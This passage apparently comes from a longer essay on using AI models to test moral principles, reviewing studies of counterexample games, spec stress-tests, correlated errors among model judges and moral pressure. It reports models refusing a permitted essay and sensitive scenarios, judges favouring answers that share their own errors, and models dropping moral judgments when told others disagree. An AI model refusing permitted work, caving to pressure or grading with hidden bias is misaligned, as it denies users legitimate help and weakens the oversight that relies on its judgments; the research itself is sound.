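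The condemnation of same-sex relations would be an easier case to start with. Bentham's essay was still unpublished in 1880, and few people defended such relations in English print before the 1890s. English books printed before 1880 include Bentham's theory that acts are wrong only if they do harm, along with many condemnations of sodomy. Researchers could train a model on these books and test whether it applies the theory to sodomy, as Bentham did in private, and whether it produces his objection about monks.

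## What passing an AI test shows about a principle

Researchers already use current AI models to look for faults in principles, though nobody seems to have asked a model to criticise the morality of its own century. The work has a practical use because AI companies train their models partly on written principles, in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and a principle that goes wrong in an unusual case may go wrong for many users. The method resembles Socrates' questioning of Polemarchus. One model proposes a case that the principle seems to get wrong, another judges whether the case counts against the principle, and a third repairs the principle or leaves it unchanged.

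Training a model on a constitution usually doesn't revise the principles in it. The model drafts an answer, criticises it in the light of the constitution and rewrites it. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) finds a real likeness between this process and reflective equilibrium, but he notes that only the answers change, and he wants companies to revise the principles too. As things stand, counterexamples don't lead to changes in the principles during training, so the fact that a principle comes through unchanged is no evidence that it is sound.

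### The counterexample game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), published in May 2026 by a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports on the full procedure, including repair. It begins with Cephalus and the borrowed weapons, then uses AI models to apply the procedure to twenty concepts, such as friend, game and lying. Each concept started with a simple definition, such as that a friend is a person you like who also likes you. One model described a realistic case that the definition would misclassify, and another revised the definition to deal with it. In the longer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for fifty rounds. In the shorter version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both tasks for ten rounds.

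Some of the early cases were good. Opus challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and all five human raters accepted the counterexample. Other cases failed, such as a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, which Opus offered against the definition of neighbours as people who live close together. The raters answered that two miles can be close in the country.

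Human raters accepted an average of 32% of sixty counterexamples from the early rounds, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and Opus, Opus had accepted a case that the rater rejected. Pairs of raters agreed with each other on only 57% to 78% of the cases, but the difference in leniency is too large and too one-sided to be explained by human disagreement.

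Unlike the jurists who explain away the case of the madman's weapons, a lenient judge does harm by accepting counterexamples that reveal no real flaw. The next model then adds a clause to solve a problem that never existed. Over fifty rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, and human raters would probably have accepted even fewer.

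Nine attacks out of ten now failed, but accuracy had stayed level, so it is more likely that the models had run out of good objections than that the definitions had become very good. A long list of clauses also makes a definition harder to attack without making it any truer, because the attacker has to find a case that none of the clauses covers. The theologians who wrote on usury similarly added exceptions for losses, for forgone profit and for giving up the mere chance to invest, until hardly any loan was left that could be used as an objection to the ban.

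The formula for survival uses the same chance of success for every critic. In the counterexample game that chance fell by about four fifths, so the last ten rounds tested the definitions much less than the first ten did. Opus, a stronger model, did better at first when playing alone. It judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only between 17% and 30% after five rounds. Newer models may keep finding valid counterexamples for longer.

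These were definitions of concepts, which, unlike moral principles, have to fit how people use words. Opus defended one disputed counterexample to a definition of "game", children's make-believe without rules, partly by saying that people commonly call it a game. That is a fair argument about what a word means, but the same kind of argument would have wrongly supported slavery, which most people in Aristotle's Athens called just.

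### Searching for disagreement

Another method is to look for cases on which models disagree, without first deciding which answer is right. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Complying may be bad for the business.

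Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged widely in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement pointed to faults in the principles by comparing the answers of five OpenAI models with the specification that OpenAI publishes for them. All five models failed this check in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where their answers were most alike. Some of these failures exposed contradictions in the specification. Under the specification, models should assume that users mean well and also avoid helping with harm, but a model may be unable to do both when a user asks for risky information that might be for research. Searching for such conflicts is useful because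 a company can fix the ones it finds.

The models that did the checking agreed only moderately. Any two of the three gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, found fault with 48% of answers while the others found fault with about 36%. They often interpreted a principle differently. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and one of the OpenAI models supplied it. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. If competent readers cannot agree on what a principle forbids, a case it seems to survive is a weak test of that principle.

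This method also cannot find an error that all the models share, because it measures disagreement by how far the scores spread. If all twelve models score 5, the spread is zero, whether they are all right or all wrong. Suppose someone had run the same search on twelve theologians in 1450. They would have disagreed about whether a lender may charge for profit he has forgone, so the search would have picked out that question for study. But the search would have missed the most important question, whether he may charge simply because a hundred coins today are worth more than a hundred next year, because they would all have said no.

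Zhang and colleagues did catch one failure that all the OpenAI models shared. The models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Arguably, the specification should change here, not the models. The researchers could notice the failure only because they had a written document to compare the answers with, and no such document exists for a moral error that everyone shares.

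### How often models make the same mistakes

On questions with known answers, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that had each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of the overlap among accurate models may come from the questions, since those that the best models get wrong may have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

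*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, and shows how it distorts judging. The researchers had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate model in another family. In the counterexample game, Opus had written the sixty cases it judged so leniently.

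The correlation is higher still in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, whereas he puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for effective critics, the three models count as about 1.2 independent critics (Spiro's own estimate is 1.3). Part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also found that the models were overconfident about much the same subjects as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. He compared only five subjects, though, so the pattern could be chance.

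Newer models have since replaced most of the ones in these studies, but the problem remains. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error together almost eight times as often as independent judges would. Five small, freely available models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, were much less accurate but much more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that current models can provide at most about 2.6 independent votes, however large the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two from 32 models that judged how one sentence relates to another.

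| Panel | Task | Mean correlation of errors | Independent judges it counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models of about 2024 (Spiro) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three leading models of 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Choosing the safer answer | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Nine models (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | Judging how sentences are related | 0.39 | 2.2 |
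| Ten judges from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Even a low correlation does not guarantee a safe panel. Hossain and colleagues found that when only some of the judges share a weakness, the average correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts get worse. Comparing the judges in pairs can hide the assumption that matters, as it can with human critics.

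### From factual questions to moral ones

Researchers can count models' factual errors because they have an answer key. They have no such key for morality, so they can measure how often models agree but not how often they are wrong together. In the table's closest thing to a moral test, models choose the safer answer and are scored against human judgments. The three leading models matched those judgments only 71% of the time. When all three departed from the key, their answers may have reflected a shared error or something that the human labellers missed.

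There is some reason to expect more shared error about morality than about facts. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, somebody can look it up. If it repeats a moral mistake that its developers and most of its users also make, nobody will complain. But companies deliberately give their models different characters. Zhang and colleagues found that in hard cases, answers from Claude models more often appealed to ethical responsibility and answers from OpenAI's models to efficiency. This difference suggests some independence.

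The direct evidence shows that models broadly agree but differ in emphasis. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put five classic dilemmas to models from eight developers. The models gave different reasons, and some were more willing to decide than others, but their judgments broadly converged on preventing harm and being fair. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports systematic differences between developers. Yet most of the models gave more weight to the concerns of liberals and less to those of conservatives than a sample of American adults did, and the more capable models differed further from that sample. The samples were small.

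Agreement among models can be hard to interpret. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models predicted people would care more about loyalty as a relationship grew closer, but loyalty had little influence on the models' own decisions. This could mean that the models all overlook a real duty of loyalty to those close to us or, if there is no such duty, that they all avoid a common human bias.

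A study of moral compromises gives clearer evidence that models share a preference that people lack. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two compromises to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. People had written the compromises for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the rest. Human participants chose a compromise 60% of the time when a person had written it and 62% when GPT-5 had. Fifteen models did so 41% and 82% of the time, and the gap was about as wide for models from other companies as for GPT-5 itself.

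GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas, so this was not a controlled comparison. But human participants judged the same dilemmas and showed almost no gap, so the dilemmas are unlikely to explain the models' gap. A panel of models might therefore approve a repaired principle because a model wrote the repair, and human readers might not agree.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, find a sharper difference between factual and moral questions. They told nine mostly small or older models that experts or a majority favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40% of the time when pushed towards the right one, and a right answer 32% of the time when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from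 bad.

That conclusion is shaky because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, as coin tosses would. If their answers were unrelated to the benchmark, pressure towards it should work about as well as pressure away from it. The study still shows that models often drop a moral judgment merely because they are told that others reject it. This is a serious fault in a critic of accepted principles, since most people hold the accepted view.

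### Training a model to argue

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet at Google DeepMind tested whether training could make a model a better moral critic, and reported the result in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4, then argued each dilemma from an assigned theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments each time and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

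The model became more consistent after training. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time afterwards. Order also swayed the philosophers who read about Switch and Push, so this looks like progress.

The model's judgment did not improve along with its consistency. When given everyday quarrels told once from each side, it sided with the narrator both times in 45% of cases before training and 44% afterwards. After training, it accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often, and its score at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its style changed most. It used "must" and "should" far more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because".

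Choosing the accepted moral of a fable is a modest test of moral judgment, and a larger model might have learned more. But anyone who had checked only for consistency would have thought the training a success. Brandt's complaint about reshuffled prejudices applies here too, because a principle can be consistent and still be wrong, as with Grotius's rule about enslaving captives, which was later rejected.

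### The case for AI testers

The evidence so far is discouraging, but human critics did badly too, and AI testers have some advantages over them.

Some principles may have lasted because few people tested them and later writers copied earlier ones. AI systems can help remedy that by producing hundreds of thousands of cases, far more than people could try. They might well have come up with the case of the enslaved brother and the free one. Quality need not be a problem either, since Choi and colleagues found that evaluators generally preferred the alternatives that models wrote to those that people wrote, though the models' alternatives tended to be less practical. But producing more cases does not correct a shared assumption, because an assumption that blocks the first thousand cases will also block the next million.

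A model also cannot be put in the pillory, so the fear that kept Bentham from publishing his essay does not apply, but refusals can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues lost many scenarios on sensitive subjects because the models refused to write them. Most developers have good reasons for such refusals, which in this study mainly affected dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. Still, a model that will not discuss a subject cannot find flaws in the principles about it, and the people who decide what it may discuss have some of the power that Bishop Tempier had in Paris.

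Another advantage is that a model doesn't benefit from the practice under test. It owns no plantation and eats no meat, so it has no motive to defend slavery or underrate a cow's mind. Yet *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models readily recognise statements that discriminate against animals but often treat them as morally acceptable, especially when the animals are farmed. The models presumably learned this from people who did have a motive, so self-interest can still shape a model's views indirectly. Without that motive, a model might give up the view more easily than those people when given a good argument, and an experiment could test this. A model's independence is more doubtful on questions about what AI companies may do, because it was trained by a company with a stake in the answer.

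People can also ask a model to argue from premises it does not normally use. Poulain de la Barre had to write the case for men's superiority himself because nobody would refute him, but a model will produce arguments for either side on request. This should help when critics and defenders share a premise, provided somebody thinks to ask for arguments that drop it. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their model argued in much the same confident style for every theory, and they warn that such training could produce persuasive excuses for a verdict fixed in advance.

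None of these advantages helps when people have already heard a counterexample and ignored it. The Holy Office conceded the main point about stolen Africans in 1686, and using a machine to repeat it would have changed nothing.

The value of a passed test therefore depends mostly on whether the AI testers share the assumptions of earlier human critics. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of a blocking assumption limited confidence to 77%. If the principle then survives an enormous AI test, and the models have an independent 30% chance of being blocked, confidence rises to 92%, as it did with two independent traditions. But if the models learned from our writing, and so have an 80% chance of being blocked whenever we are, confidence rises only to 81%.

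### Making testers more independent

One way to lower that 80% is to vary the premises. A researcher could ask models to list everything that a principle's defenders and critics both take for granted, then deny each item in turn and search again for counterexamples. With Polemarchus's rule, the researcher would soon reach the assumption that a just man may harm somebody. The method works only for assumptions that are listed, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to write down. The judge also has to accept each denial for the sake of argument, or it will dismiss the counterexamples that depend on it.

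Another remedy is to choose testers that learned from different texts. Using models from several companies is not enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were at least as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small ones (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and made the majority vote slightly more accurate on the safety questions. Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong but redundant members of panels of five or seven with weaker ones, which made the panels much more varied and no less accurate.

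These gains are real but start from a low base, and weaker models may differ from strong ones mainly by making more mistakes. Models trained on old texts would differ in their training data. One trained on classical Chinese, for example, would not have learned its morals from Aristotle or Augustine. Such models currently argue too poorly to replace the leading ones, but they could propose cases for a stronger model to work out, or judge cases that a modern panel had dismissed.

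The people whom a principle affects could also act as judges. Models learn about them only from texts, and the people with most to say about slavery or disability have often written the least. Zhang and colleagues mention a project that gathered suggestions from 1,002 members of the public for a model's constitution. That is better than relying only on a company's staff, but the people whom a principle harms may be a tiny share of such a sample. It would be better to recruit them specially and record their verdicts separately, so that readers can see when a majority has outvoted them. Anderson would expect even this to have less effect than organised resistance, because a slave owner can ignore a survey more easily than a refusal to work. For farmed animals, the nearest substitute is experiments like the one with the mink.

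Finally, researchers can check whether a tester catches errors they already know about. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check for model judges, using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share. In ethics, the known errors could be rejected principles such as natural slavery. Current models have been trained on text that rejects these principles, so this check suits models trained only on old text better.

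A researcher could also plant new errors by altering a sound principle so that it fails in one rare kind of case. She could then count how often the tester finds the fault. This would measure how well the tester searches and show when a search has stopped finding faults, as happened in the counterexample game. It would reveal much less about shared assumptions, because the researcher can plant only errors she can recognise.
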